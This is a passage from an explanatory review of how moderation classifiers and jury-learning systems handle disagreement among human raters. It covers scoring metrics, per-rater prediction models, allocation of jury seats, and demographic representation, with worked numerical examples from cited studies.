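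They also describe the oracle's scores as the best that any classifier could achieve. This is true of accuracy but not of ROC AUC, because the oracle only outputs yes or no. Take two comments, one that 40 percent of raters find toxic and one that nobody does. The oracle gives both a 0 and gets an ROC AUC of 0.5. A classifier that predicted the shares would rank the first comment higher and get 0.81. So a classifier could rank comments by toxicity better than the oracle's 0.73, which reflects the information lost by giving only yes-or-no answers.

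The classifiers of 2021 are long out of date, but better ones face the same limit on single decisions. Whatever a platform does with the post in the running example, at most six of the ten raters will agree with it. The deconvolution shows this limit but doesn't change the decision, because siding with the majority on every post still gives the best accuracy. Gordon and colleagues recognise that this risks a tyranny of the majority, and *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) later proposed that platforms choose explicitly whose labels count.

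### Measuring a predicted distribution

The Learning With Disagreements shared tasks, a series of public competitions, have used several ways to score classifiers that predict the whole distribution. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes an edition in which 30 teams submitted predictions for datasets of abusive or offensive language. The main score was cross-entropy, which is the log loss described above, averaged over posts, with the raters' distribution as the target.

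Cross-entropy is awkward to interpret because a perfect prediction scores 0 only when the raters are unanimous. Predicting exactly 0.4 for the running example still scores 0.67. Datasets with more disagreement therefore produce worse scores. The winning score was 0.185 for conversations with chatbots, where raters agreed fully on 86 percent of items, and 0.472 for a set of tweets that its creators had selected to provoke disagreement. Comparing these two scores reveals little about how well the teams did on each dataset.

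Cross-entropy also penalizes errors of the same size very differently. If one rater in ten would remove a post, predictions of 0.2 and 0 are both off by ten percentage points, but the first gives a loss of 0.36, barely above the minimum of 0.33, while the second gives an infinite loss. This harshness is partly justified, since a prediction of 0 means that no rater would remove the post. But it also means that a single stray verdict could ruin the score of an otherwise excellent system.

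The teams' systems did worst on the posts that divided raters most evenly, where the 14 best systems failed to match the majority label 46 percent of the time, little better than chance. The systems' weaknesses explain only part of this error. When five raters split 3–2, replacing one of them could reverse the majority, so the "correct" label is itself close to random.

For the next edition, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) replaced cross-entropy with measures on which a perfect prediction always gets 0. Manhattan distance adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. Predicting 30 percent "remove" for the running example is off by 0.1 on each verdict, for a total distance of 0.2. For judgments on a scale, the organisers used Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted judgments would have to move along the scale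 to match the real ones. If every rater gives a post 1 out of 5 for severity, predicting that they will all say 2 gives a distance of 1, and predicting that they will all say 5 gives a distance of 4. Manhattan distance would be the same for both predictions.

The 2025 datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another, so the results are only indirect evidence about moderation. On irony in posts and replies across nine languages, the best system had a Manhattan distance of 0.422, compared with 0.518 for a baseline that guessed the same distribution every time. This means the best system's estimate of the share of annotators who saw irony was off by about 21 percentage points on average, and the baseline's by about 26.

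Some of that error comes from having few raters. The irony dataset had about five per item. If 40 percent of a population would call a reply ironic, the share in a random sample of five will differ from 40 percent by 17 points on average, so even a system that predicted the population's share exactly would look quite inaccurate. Better predictions of public disagreement will probably require more raters per post as well as better models. The three top teams produced their distributions by predicting each rater's answer and adding the answers up, but every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data.

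### Choosing posts for human review

A platform might not need to predict the distribution of labels if its classifier had low confidence on the same posts that divide people. Meta already lets human reviewers make the final decision when a classifier has low confidence. Whether this sends contested posts to reviewers depends on how closely low confidence matches disagreement among people, and two papers from 2026 report different results on this.

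*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) used conformal prediction, which checks a model's uncertainty against posts that people have already labelled. The method scores how badly the human labels fit the model's predictions on those posts. If a label for a new post fits worse than nearly all the earlier ones, that may indicate a problem. The study tested four language models, with between one and eight billion parameters, on four datasets about hate speech, violence, offensiveness and unacceptable comments. Uncertainty rose with disagreement, but the link was much stronger in some datasets than in others.

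They also looked at "ghost predictions", where a model predicts a label that no human rater chose. The larger models were less confident than the smaller ones overall, but more confident when making ghost predictions. If this holds for the much larger models that platforms can now use, checking for low confidence would be a poor way to catch these predictions. The number of ghost predictions is hard to compare across datasets, though. One dataset had 32 raters per message, who together used 92 percent of the available labels, so there were few unused labels for a model to predict.

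Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments, each with a known share of raters who had called it toxic. The model's confidence was essentially unrelated to disagreement among raters, with a correlation of −0.04. Using low confidence to identify the most contested quarter of comments gave an ROC AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. For example, the model gave a toxicity score of 0.96 to "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which only 59 percent of raters had called toxic.

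Yadav found essentially no relationship between confidence and disagreement (a correlation of −0.04), despite warning that the two can run in opposite directions. The result also covers only one anonymised product. Perspective API and other specialist toxicity classifiers were clearly less confident about contested comments, with ROC AUCs of up to 0.77 on a smaller sample, although several had been trained on the same collection of comments.

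A classifier can be confident about a comment even when many people disagree about it. If 59 percent of people find a comment toxic, a panel of 101 will have a majority for "toxic" about 97 percent of the time, so a classifier that predicts the panel's majority should be very confident. This cannot fully explain Yadav's result, because the model was also badly calibrated and often overestimated how many people would find a comment toxic.

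Yadav got a better signal by asking the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat, an insult or an attack on someone's identity, and measuring its uncertainty across the answers. This method identified the most contested comments with an ROC AUC of 0.75, but the figure dropped to 0.52 on a second dataset, about hate speech. The questions matched how raters disagreed about toxicity, but apparently not how they disagreed about hate speech. A platform would have to test any such signal on its own posts, with several raters per post.

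Even a perfect measure of disagreement might not identify the posts where human review reduces the expected penalty most. In Yadav's main example, the penalty is 5 for keeping a toxic comment, 1 for removing an acceptable one, and 0.5 for sending a comment to a human. If the share of raters who call a comment toxic is used as the probability that it is toxic, the expected penalties are as follows.

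| Share calling it toxic | Cost of keeping | Cost of removing | Saved by human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | Nothing |
| 17% (one in six) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | Nothing |
| 90% | 4.50 | 0.10 | Nothing |

Review reduces expected loss most when one in six raters call a comment toxic, because keeping and removing it then have equal expected loss. At 50 percent, where raters disagree most, removing the comment has a much lower expected loss than keeping it, so review doesn't help. In the experiment, choosing comments for review by the model's low confidence reduced losses, while choosing them by the six-question signal did hardly better than choosing at random. Yadav attributes the success of the confidence method to a coincidence. The model overestimated toxicity so much that a score of 0.5, where its confidence was lowest,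 corresponded to about 24 percent of raters calling a comment toxic, which is near the one-in-six threshold.

The table depends on treating a split vote as uncertainty about a fact, but Yadav acknowledges that when half of raters object, the number reflects a conflict of values and not a 50 percent chance of error. A platform should send reviewers posts near the removal threshold if their job is to prevent expensive mistakes, but posts that split raters if their job is to make considered judgments where people's values divide. The second approach will save less money. A post containing a reclaimed slur could easily split raters without coming near the removal threshold.

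### Learning from outvoted raters

A record of disagreement might also make better training data. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than majority voting did. They trained models to write text, not to moderate it.

The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender on a five-point scale for toxicity and four other qualities. About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt–response pairs, and they disagreed on roughly 85 percent of the pairs. The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models, handling the disagreement in five ways, and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, score the toxicity of the models' responses.

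| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each pair | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only pairs with full agreement | −0.039 |

The 53 percent comes from comparing 0.242 with 0.158. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, but averaging (second row) worked nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it reduces each pair to one number, just as majority voting does. The improvement may have come from information about how toxic a response seemed overall, which an average retains and a majority vote discards, rather than from information about who disagreed with whom. The poor result for full agreement is unsurprising, because that rule throws away most of the data.

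We should not expect the same gain in moderation. Lower toxicity is a sensible goal for a chatbot, but a moderation system could reduce toxicity simply by removing more posts, including posts with reclaimed slurs that most raters would keep. The experiment shows that outvoted raters' judgments can improve a model on one value, but not how a platform should act when values conflict.

### What a 40 percent share leaves out

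A distribution from ten raters is a rough estimate. If the ten in the running example were a random sample of users, their 4–6 split would be compatible with anything from about 17 to 69 percent of all users wanting the post removed. Majority labels have the same uncertainty, but a platform that sets a threshold at 0.3 relies on the share itself and needs many more raters to know whether a post falls above or below it.

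The share also doesn't show who objected. In the running example, two of the eight raters in group A and both raters in group B want the post removed. The distribution would be the same if four raters in group A and none in group B wanted it removed. In one dataset from the 2023 competition, three Muslim immigrants to the United Kingdom and three other people judged 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the Muslim raters saw hate speech and the others did not. Each of those tweets has a 50–50 distribution, which a tweet can also have when raters disagree within each group.

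A distribution of labels also doesn't show how strongly raters feel. A rater who would slightly prefer not to see a post adds as much to the 40 percent as one who would leave the platform because of it. Asking for a rating from 1 to 5 would help a little, though raters who feel equally strongly may choose different numbers.

A platform could try to respect the whole distribution by removing the post with 40 percent probability. Across a hundred similar posts, each side would get its way roughly in proportion to its size, whereas under a fixed rule the minority would never get its way. The proposal resembles distributional pluralism, the idea that an AI system's answers should vary in the same proportions as a population's views.

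Deciding removals by lot is a bad idea. If 60 percent of raters would keep a post and 40 percent would remove it, a randomly chosen rater agrees with the decision 60 percent of the time when the platform always keeps the post, but only 52 percent of the time when it draws lots (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). Drawing lots would also be easy to exploit, since someone who posted the same message three times would have a 94 percent chance that at least one copy survived. Above all, the platform would treat like cases differently. Two people could write the same birthday message to the same kind of friend, and one would lose the post while the other kept it. If the first writer appealed, any reason the platform gave for the removal would apply equally to the second writer's post.

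## Predicting individual raters and choosing a jury

To know who objects to a post, and not just how many people do, a platform has to store each verdict with the rater who gave it. But these records cover only posts that people have already judged, and a platform receives too many new posts to show them all to the same raters. Researchers have therefore built models that predict how each rater would judge a post they haven't seen.

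### One prediction per rater

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran described an early version in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021). Their classifier has a shared encoder that turns each post into a list of numbers. Each rater has a separate output layer, or "head", that uses those numbers to predict the rater's verdict. They tested it on posts from the social network Gab that 18 raters had judged. Against majority labels, the classifier had an F1 score (which falls with both missed hate speech and false alarms) of 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for a classifier trained on the majority labels. Against individual raters' labels, it scored 63.2. The gain on majority labels is small, but the heads also predict who will dissent, which a single-label classifier cannot do. However, a head learns poorly when its rater has judged few posts.

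Later models mostly replace the heads with a representation of each rater. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, describes the general form. The encoder turns a post *x* into a list of numbers *h*, the model stores another list *e* for each rater, and a function of *h* and *e* gives the probability *p*(*y* | *h*, *e*) of each verdict *y*.

In a toy version, *h* might have two entries, 2 for how offensive the words are and 1 for how friendly the tone is. A rater whose list is (1, −1) gives the post a score of 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, which the standard logistic function converts into a 73 percent chance of "remove". A rater who cares more about tone, with the list (0.5, −2), gives it a score of −1, or a 27 percent chance. Real lists are much longer, and their entries are rarely this easy to interpret.

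Because all raters share the encoder and the function, the model can fill gaps in one rater's record with what it has learned from raters who judge similarly. Xu and Jurgens call this partial pooling and find it in the most successful models. But a model that relies too much on other raters may wrongly predict that an unusual rater shares their opinions. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports a similar problem in a language model that received only a rater's ID. The model distinguished raters only weakly, perhaps because it had learned to predict an average rater and made little use of the ID. Giving each rater a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, preserved individual habits better, although the task involved explaining labels rather than moderating posts.

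Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, took the opposite approach, grouping raters who tended to agree and training a classifier with one head per group. Across 13 hate speech datasets, 12 of them in African languages, it averaged a macro-F1 of 73.9 out of 100, compared with 61.2 for a classifier trained on majority labels. About two-fifths of the gain comes from isiZulu. The majority-label classifier scored only 21 there, even though raters agreed fully on 81 percent of posts, so its training had probably failed.

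In seven of the 13 datasets, there were too few raters to group, so each rater got a separate head. In the other six, grouped heads averaged 72.1 and individual heads 71.5, while the majority-label classifier averaged 64.3. Using multiple heads therefore seems to help, but grouping raters mainly saves computing. Belay and colleagues also scored every method against majority labels, so their results cannot show whether any of the methods represents outvoted raters better.

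### How jury learning reaches a verdict

After predicting every rater's response, a platform still needs a rule for turning those predictions into a decision. *Jury Learning*, by Gordon and colleagues, adds such a rule and leaves an important part of it to the person who runs the system. They demonstrate it on a dataset in which 17,280 Americans rated about 107,000 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with five raters per comment. Their model combines a text encoder with a design from recommender systems, the software that predicts which films a viewer will like. For each new comment, the model works as follows.

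1. The practitioner allots the seats, normally twelve. A seat can specify one characteristic, such as "Black", or several, such as "conservative Hispanic man".
2. The software fills each seat with a randomly chosen rater from the dataset who fits the description.
3. The model predicts the score that each of these raters would give the comment.
4. The software averages the twelve scores. If the raters chose between two labels instead, it takes a majority vote.
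5. It repeats the draw, 100 times in the evaluation, and reports the median of the 100 averages, along with the share of juries that reached each verdict.

The last step, a "median of means", protects the outcome from an unusual draw of jurors or a few badly predicted ones. It does not help much if the model misjudges most raters in the same direction, because nearly every jury will then contain the same error.

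Averaging jurors' scores can produce a different verdict from counting their votes. Gordon and colleagues treat a comment as toxic when the jury's average is at least 1, the score for "slightly toxic". Three jurors who give a comment a 4 can outweigh nine who give it a 0. But if eleven jurors give it a 1 and the twelfth gives it a 0, the average is 0.92 and the comment passes, although eleven of the twelve found it slightly toxic. Averaging takes into account how strongly jurors feel, which a label distribution leaves out, but it relies on raters using the scale in the same way.

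The allocation of jury seats can also change with the comment's subject. A practitioner might reserve six seats for women when a comment mentions #MeToo, and six for Black raters when it mentions Black Lives Matter.

### Twelve seats for the running example

The ten raters in the running example would keep the post by six votes to four. Suppose they represent a larger pool, in which a quarter of group A and all of group B want the post removed, and the practitioner gives each group six seats on a jury. The expected number of votes for removal is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 from group A and 6 from group B, or 7.5 out of 12. In about 82 percent of these juries, at least one juror from group A votes with group B and the post comes down, while the remaining 18 percent are tied.

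| Seats for A | Seats for B | Expected votes to remove | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4.5 | Keep |
| 9 | 3 | 5.25 | Keep |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | Tie |
| 7 | 5 | 6.75 | Remove |
| 6 | 6 | 7.5 | Remove |

A counterfactual jury is the jury closest to the chosen one that would reach the opposite verdict. To find it, the software minimises the sum of (*p* − *q*)² over all groups, where *p* is the number of seats a group has now and *q* is its number in the alternative jury. The seats must still add up to twelve. Here, groups A and B start with six seats each, and the closest jury that reverses the verdict has nine seats for A and three for B, at a distance of 3² + 3² = 18. Anyone reviewing the removal would learn that three seats would have to move from B to A to reverse it. If moving one seat were enough, they would know that the verdict was fragile.

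The real software would not convene this jury, because group B has only two raters for six seats. This safeguard is sensible because two raters can misrepresent their group. If only 70 percent of group B wanted such posts removed, two randomly chosen members would still both say "remove" 49 percent of the time. At the 70 percent rate, the expected vote would be 1.5 + 4.2 = 5.7, and the post would stay up.

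### What moderators chose, and what changed

Gordon and colleagues first tested the predictions on 5,000 comments that the model had not been trained on. A standard classifier, which gives each comment one score for everybody, was off from individual raters' scores by an average of 0.90 points on the five-point scale. The error fell to 0.81 with a version of their model that used only each rater's groups, and to 0.61 with the full model, which also used the rater's identity. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from adding information about the individual rater.

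They then asked 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord, to look at sample comments and fill the twelve seats of a jury for an imaginary platform, choosing jurors by race, gender and political affiliation. They analysed sixteen of these juries. On average, 74 percent of the raters of a comment in the dataset were White. The juries had 2.9 times the raters' share of non-White members, or roughly nine seats in twelve, and 31.5 times their share of non-binary members, which was very low. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritised groups that the sample comments targeted.

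For the kinds of jurors the moderators picked, the standard classifier's average error was 1.05, and jury learning cut it to 0.62. The juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6 percent of comments. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed about these comments 46 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the rest.

The new jurors do not necessarily account for all of the 13.6 percent of verdicts that changed, because the comparison changed both the jury and the model. Gordon and colleagues report that their model also predicts the average score of ten ordinary raters better than the standard classifier does, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41. So even a jury with the same make-up as the dataset would have changed some verdicts. Comparing that jury with the new one on the same model would have isolated the effect of the jury's make-up. The study also did not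 ask members of a real community which decisions they preferred, so it does not show that the changed verdicts were better.

### How much a person's own ratings help

The text encoder in jury learning dates from 2020, and platforms can now ask a general-purpose language model to imitate a rater. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. The researchers had a language model generate more than 62,000 prompts that a user might send to an AI system, from harmless to clearly dangerous. An algorithm selected 150 of these, with an emphasis on borderline cases, and 100 Americans rated the harmfulness of every one from 0 to 100, producing 15,000 ratings. The researchers then gave language models 100 of the prompts with their ratings and had them predict the ratings for the other 50.

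| What GPT-4.1 received | Average error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No ratings | 26.3 |
| Average ratings of all 100 people | 25.4 |
| A written summary of the person's values | 23.3 |
| The person's own 100 ratings | 19.6 |

Random guessing was off by 38.6 points. Giving the model a person's own ratings reduced the error by almost a quarter compared with giving it average ratings. Average ratings were barely better than no ratings. When a language model summarized the person's values from the same ratings, the summary lost much of the useful information. With the person's ratings, GPT-5 was off by 19.5 points, no better than the older GPT-4.1, so a stronger model was not enough to remove the remaining error.

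Some of the gain may have little to do with values. One person may use the top of the scale freely while another rarely goes above 60, and a model can learn this from their past ratings without learning what either considers harmful. The results also may not carry over to posts, because the ratings are of requests to an AI system, which have no target who might read them and no community whose words they reclaim. Few users will rate 100 items before a platform first predicts their ratings. Most raters in the jury learning dataset had judged only about 20.

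### Which raters are hard to predict

Critics of rater-level models worry that people with few recorded judgments will get the worst predictions. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested this with 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, covering offensive language and subjects such as politeness and emotion. For each rater, they calculated how many texts the rater had skipped and how often other raters of the same text had given a different answer. They measured error as the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, divided by the square of the scale's range.

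Disagreement with other raters increased prediction error far more than missing data did. A rater who disagreed with others one standard deviation more than average had an error 0.025 higher, which adds 0.4 to the squared error on a scale from 0 to 4. One standard deviation more missing data added only 0.001, which was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval upper bound 0.003). People with unpopular opinions therefore seem to be at a greater disadvantage than people who have given few ratings.

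This is a problem for jury learning, which is meant to give dissenters a voice. But careless raters also disagree with everyone, and no model can predict a random answer, so part of the extra error may come from mistakes rather than minority values. The study was correlational, and every rater had at least one judgment in the training data. It also did not test language models that are given a person's past ratings, the method that worked best for Li and colleagues.

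A group with few raters poses a different problem from a rater with few judgments. In the jury learning test, Hispanic raters were the smallest of the four racial groups that Gordon and colleagues compared, with 424 people, yet the model predicted them best, with an error of 0.57. For the 9,087 White raters the error was 0.60. The largest error, 0.65, was for Black raters, for whom the standard classifier did much worse, at 1.12. Small numbers did not make these individuals harder to predict, but a few dozen people can still be a poor sample of everyone who shares their background. Xu and Jurgens warn that when a model has little data on a group, its predictions may reflect stereotypes. (Whether a person's demographic group predicts her verdict at all is a separate question.)

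Recruiting more people may not help if a platform uses a language model without fitting it to them. Men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa were the largest group of raters in a study by Lai and colleagues, with 169 people, but the four models usually resembled this group least. About 22 percent of these men were among the quarter of raters most similar to the model, compared with 29 percent of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The evidence is thin because the method reduces each rater to three numbers, and because the pattern held for only two of the four models when the researchers profiled the models on the comments these raters had judged.

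### Jurors who never agreed to serve

Real jurors know that they are deciding a case. The people in the jury learning dataset agreed to rate comments, which is different from agreeing to let software vote in their name on posts they will never see. Defenders can answer that every classifier uses raters' judgments in ways the raters never hear about, and that jury learning at least shows whose judgments they are. But the interface displays each juror's background and past ratings, which might let an outsider identify the person. Gordon and colleagues propose warning raters that others could recover sensitive details such as sexual orientation. They also suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise so that a model reveals little about any one person. A platform could also ask raters for consent and let them withdraw.

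Predicted jurors also do not deliberate. Gordon and colleagues accept this and say they borrow only two features of a jury, a group of voters and a way of selecting them. They add that deliberation can push a group towards extremes.

The omission can still change the predicted vote. When the raters in the running example first saw the post, without the friend's reply or the clearer rule, five of the eight in group A wanted it removed. A model trained on those first verdicts would predict 6 × 5/8 + 6 = 9.75 votes for removal from a jury with six seats for each group, instead of 7.5. Collecting ratings only after raters have seen the conversation and the clarified rule would fix this. But rating data can't show what the jurors would have said after listening to one another. A platform needs a jury of real users to find that out.

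### Whoever allots the seats

In the table for the running example, a practitioner decides whether the post stays up by giving group A nine seats or seven. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could leave out a relevant group on purpose or put racists on the jury by accident. Even well-meaning moderators sometimes picked jurors for their likely verdicts. Three moderators said they gave groups more or less of a voice based partly on whether those groups would recognise the toxicity that others saw.

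Yet refusing to allot seats does not produce a neutral jury, because a classifier trained on majority labels already has an implicit one, made up of whoever happened to label the data. Chen and Lee, who ran simulations on the same toxicity ratings, conclude that gaps in who moderates leave some groups less protected than others from comments they find toxic. Allotting seats explicitly requires somebody to defend the allocation, which otherwise goes unexamined.

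Gordon and colleagues want platforms to publish their juries and let anyone try out alternatives. They compare this to American trials, where the parties can object when the other side excludes jurors on impermissible grounds. Fixing the seats before any cases arrive would also help. A practitioner could still tilt a whole category of decisions but could not easily rig a single one. Juries that change with the subject weaken this protection, because every topic brings a new allocation to argue over. An auditor can search counterfactual juries to see how fragile a verdict is, but a manipulator can use the same search to find which seats to change.

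A platform that publishes how it allocates jury seats still has to justify the allocation. With six seats for each group, a rater in group B has four times the weight of a rater in group A. That might be right if the slur targets group B and its members bear most of the harm, or wrong if they are merely stricter. The platform cannot determine from the model which is the case. Gordon and colleagues also warn that a company could use its jury to avoid blame for an unpopular decision, and they hold that the organisation that deploys the classifier remains responsible for its decisions.

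## Demographic groups as stand-ins for values

Moderators who fill jury seats by race, gender and politics assume that these traits are a good guide to people's values. They often aim for descriptive representation, which Chen and Lee define as the principle that a governing body should mirror the demographic makeup of the population it serves. A panel represents the population's values, by contrast, when its members' judgments divide the same way as the population's.

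A panel can match the raters' demographics without representing their values, and vice versa. Suppose a platform picks five of the ten raters in the running example to decide on the post by majority vote. A panel of four raters from group A and one from group B has the same demographic proportions as the ten. Six of the ten would keep the post, while two of the eight raters in group A and both raters in group B want it removed. If both of those group A raters are on the panel, it removes the post by three votes to two, which happens in 21 percent of the possible panels with this makeup. A panel of two raters who would remove the post and three who would keep it would represent the ten raters' values exactly, even if all five came from group A.

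The argument for choosing raters by demographic group makes four claims:

1. Groups differ, on average, in which posts they want removed.
2. Changing the mix of raters therefore changes which posts come down, to the benefit of groups that gain seats.
3. A panel that mirrors the population protects every group fairly.
4. Members of a group judge posts much as the rest of the group would, so a few of them can stand in for everyone.

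Demographic groups differ, and the mix of raters matters. But a demographically proportional panel can still leave some groups worse off, and members of the same group often disagree.

### Average differences between groups

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) describes the survey that supplied the ratings for jury learning, in which people rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. With other traits held constant, the odds of calling a comment at least moderately toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people as for others, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who had not. If a non-LGBTQ+ person had a 30 percent chance of giving a comment that rating, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ person would have a 41 percent chance.

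These results suggest that people at risk of harassment see more harm in the same comments, but risk cannot be the whole explanation. Belonging to a racial or ethnic minority multiplied the odds by only 1.13, and women and men did not differ significantly. The importance of religion had the largest demographic effect, with people who called it very important having 1.84 times the odds of those who called it unimportant. A quota based on the risk of harassment would miss this difference.

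Chen and Lee reanalysed judgments by 16,221 of these raters on whether 102,463 comments should be removed. Women would remove 33 percent of the comments that divided raters, and men 30 percent. Lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) raters would remove 33 percent, and others 31 percent. Racial differences were larger. In the text, Chen and Lee report 39 percent for Asian respondents and 35 percent for Black respondents, but their regression table reverses the order of these two groups, so the labels may have been swapped.

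Women wanted more comments removed than men did, even though they rated the same comments very slightly less toxic. The gap therefore seems to arise because women think a lower level of toxicity justifies removal.

### What happens when the mix of raters changes

To see how such differences affect users, Chen and Lee simulated moderator pools of varying make-up:

1. Draw 20 raters at random, with weights that make, say, 90 percent of them men while keeping other traits close to those of a reference population.
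2. Collect every comment that at least one of the 20 rated.
3. For each comment, pick one pool member who rated it, and remove the comment if that person had said it should be removed.
4. Compare each group's average toxicity rating for all the comments with its average for those that remain.
5. Repeat the process 2,000 times with new pools.

Chen and Lee define a group's protection as the fall in the average toxicity its members perceive when comments are removed. For example, if women rated the toxicity of four comments 0, 1, 3 and 4, the average is 2. Removing the comment rated 4 lowers the average to 1.33, a fall of a third.

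As men's share of the pool rose from 10 to 90 percent, women's protection fell from 22.5 to 12 percent. When the pool matched the gender, age and education profile of Reddit's moderators, about three-quarters of whom were men, women's protection was 12.1 percent and men's was 15.0 percent. When it matched the American population, women's protection was 17.5 percent and men's was 14.9 percent.

The direction of the effect is plausible, but the simulation probably exaggerates its size, because the people who make the decisions also supply the ratings that measure the results. Only about five people rated each comment, so a Black rater was often the only Black person to rate it. If she removes a comment that she alone finds toxic, the simulation may count this as protection for Black users in general. The 63,120 ratings by Black respondents cover about 49,000 comments, so on average a Black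 rater's own score makes up 78 percent of her group's mean score for a comment. The share is 93 percent for Hispanic raters, 38 percent for women and 28 percent for White raters.

A second version of the simulation weakens this link. Chen and Lee trained a model, similar to the one in jury learning, to predict how each rater would judge comments she hadn't seen, so any pool member could decide any comment. In the original version, replacing the nationally representative pool with one that resembled people with moderating experience, or Reddit's moderators, cut Hispanic users' protection by 11 or 12 percentage points. With predicted decisions, the loss was 3 or 4 points. But the predictions blur real differences between groups, so the true loss could lie in between.

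Chen and Lee also used the predictions to test rules that combine several moderators' judgments. The table shows how many more points of protection women get than men, and LGB people get than others, when women or LGB people make up 10 percent of the pool and when they make up 90 percent.

| A comment comes down if | Women minus men | LGB minus others |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer says so | −3.7 to +8.3 | −5.9 to +4.8 |
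| Three of five say so | −3.0 to +8.1 | −5.9 to +2.9 |
| Four of five say so | −1.2 to +3.9 | −2.7 to +0.8 |
| Any one of five says so | −11.9 to +21.1 | −13.8 to +18.6 |
| Eleven of twenty say so | −2.2 to +7.1 | −5.1 to +1.4 |

A group does better with more seats whichever rule applies, but how much better depends on the rule. When any one of five moderators can remove a comment, changing the pool from 10 to 90 percent women moves the gender gap by 33 points. When four of the five must agree, the same change moves the gap by only 5 points.

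### Why a proportional panel can fall short

When a single reviewer made each decision, LGB users were as well protected as others only if LGB people made up more than about 40 percent of the reviewer pool. When a majority of five reviewers decided, LGB users needed a pool that was roughly 70 percent LGB, and Black users needed one that was about 60 percent Black to be as well protected as White users. Only 6 percent of people were LGB in the American survey that Chen and Lee used as their benchmark. Black users had the lowest protection of any racial group, at 10.6 to 13.5 percent, in the pool that matched the national population and in the three others modelled on real groups.

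Part of the problem is that a small group with proportional seats almost never decides a case by itself, so it depends on others sharing its standards. If a platform randomly draws panels of five from a population that is 6 percent LGB, 73 percent of the panels will have no LGB member, and only about one in 500 will have an LGB majority.

Chen and Lee suggest that outsiders fail to recognise some of the harm that Black and LGB users see. Their regressions point to another possible reason why some toxicity remains. Among raters who gave a comment the same toxicity score, LGB people were less likely than others to want it removed. Among those who scored a comment as very toxic or worse, Black raters were less likely than White raters to want it removed. Some of the remaining toxicity may therefore be in comments that Black and LGB raters would themselves leave up. A platform that wants to protect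 groups equally has to decide whether to count what a group finds toxic or what it wants removed.

Giving a group more seats than its share of the population can close the gap, but someone then has to justify the extra seats, as when allocating jury seats.

### Disagreement among members of one group

The case for extra seats is stronger if the people who fill them can speak for their group. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested this with reclaimed slurs. They recruited 21 people through organisations for Black people, queer people and women in AI. For each of three slurs (the f-word, the n-word and the b-word), six to nine raters from a community that had reclaimed the word judged 100 posts.

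The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. It is

1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would predict. Suppose 40 percent of raters' verdicts are to report the post. Two verdicts picked at random from all posts would differ 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). If two people who judge the same post disagree 40 percent of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.48, or about 0.17.

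Across seven questions, alpha averaged 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word, far below the 0.80 that researchers usually consider high. Some of the questions were about the type of reclamation or the context of the slur. The question closest to a moderation decision asked whether a system should report the post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group. Alpha for that question was 0.17 for both the f-word and the n-word, and 0.20 for the b-word.

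Some of this disagreement comes from missing context. The raters saw only the text of each post. One in-group reader took a tweet about women wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another took it as nonsense. Members of a group often know things that outsiders don't, which is a good reason to ask them, but that knowledge varies within the group.

Interviews with seven of the raters suggest that personal history also matters. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word, because they saw it as belonging more to cisgender gay men. Under a quota for LGBTQ+ raters, this person would be interchangeable with a gay man who uses the word proudly.

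Chance and colleagues had too few raters, all linked to AI organisations, to estimate how divided these communities are as a whole. They also did not ask outsiders to judge the same posts, so insiders may still agree with each other more than outsiders do. But even this small study casts doubt on the idea that any few members can stand in for everyone. If a platform had hired two of these raters to represent their group, its decisions would have depended heavily on which two it chose.

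### Predicting a person from a group

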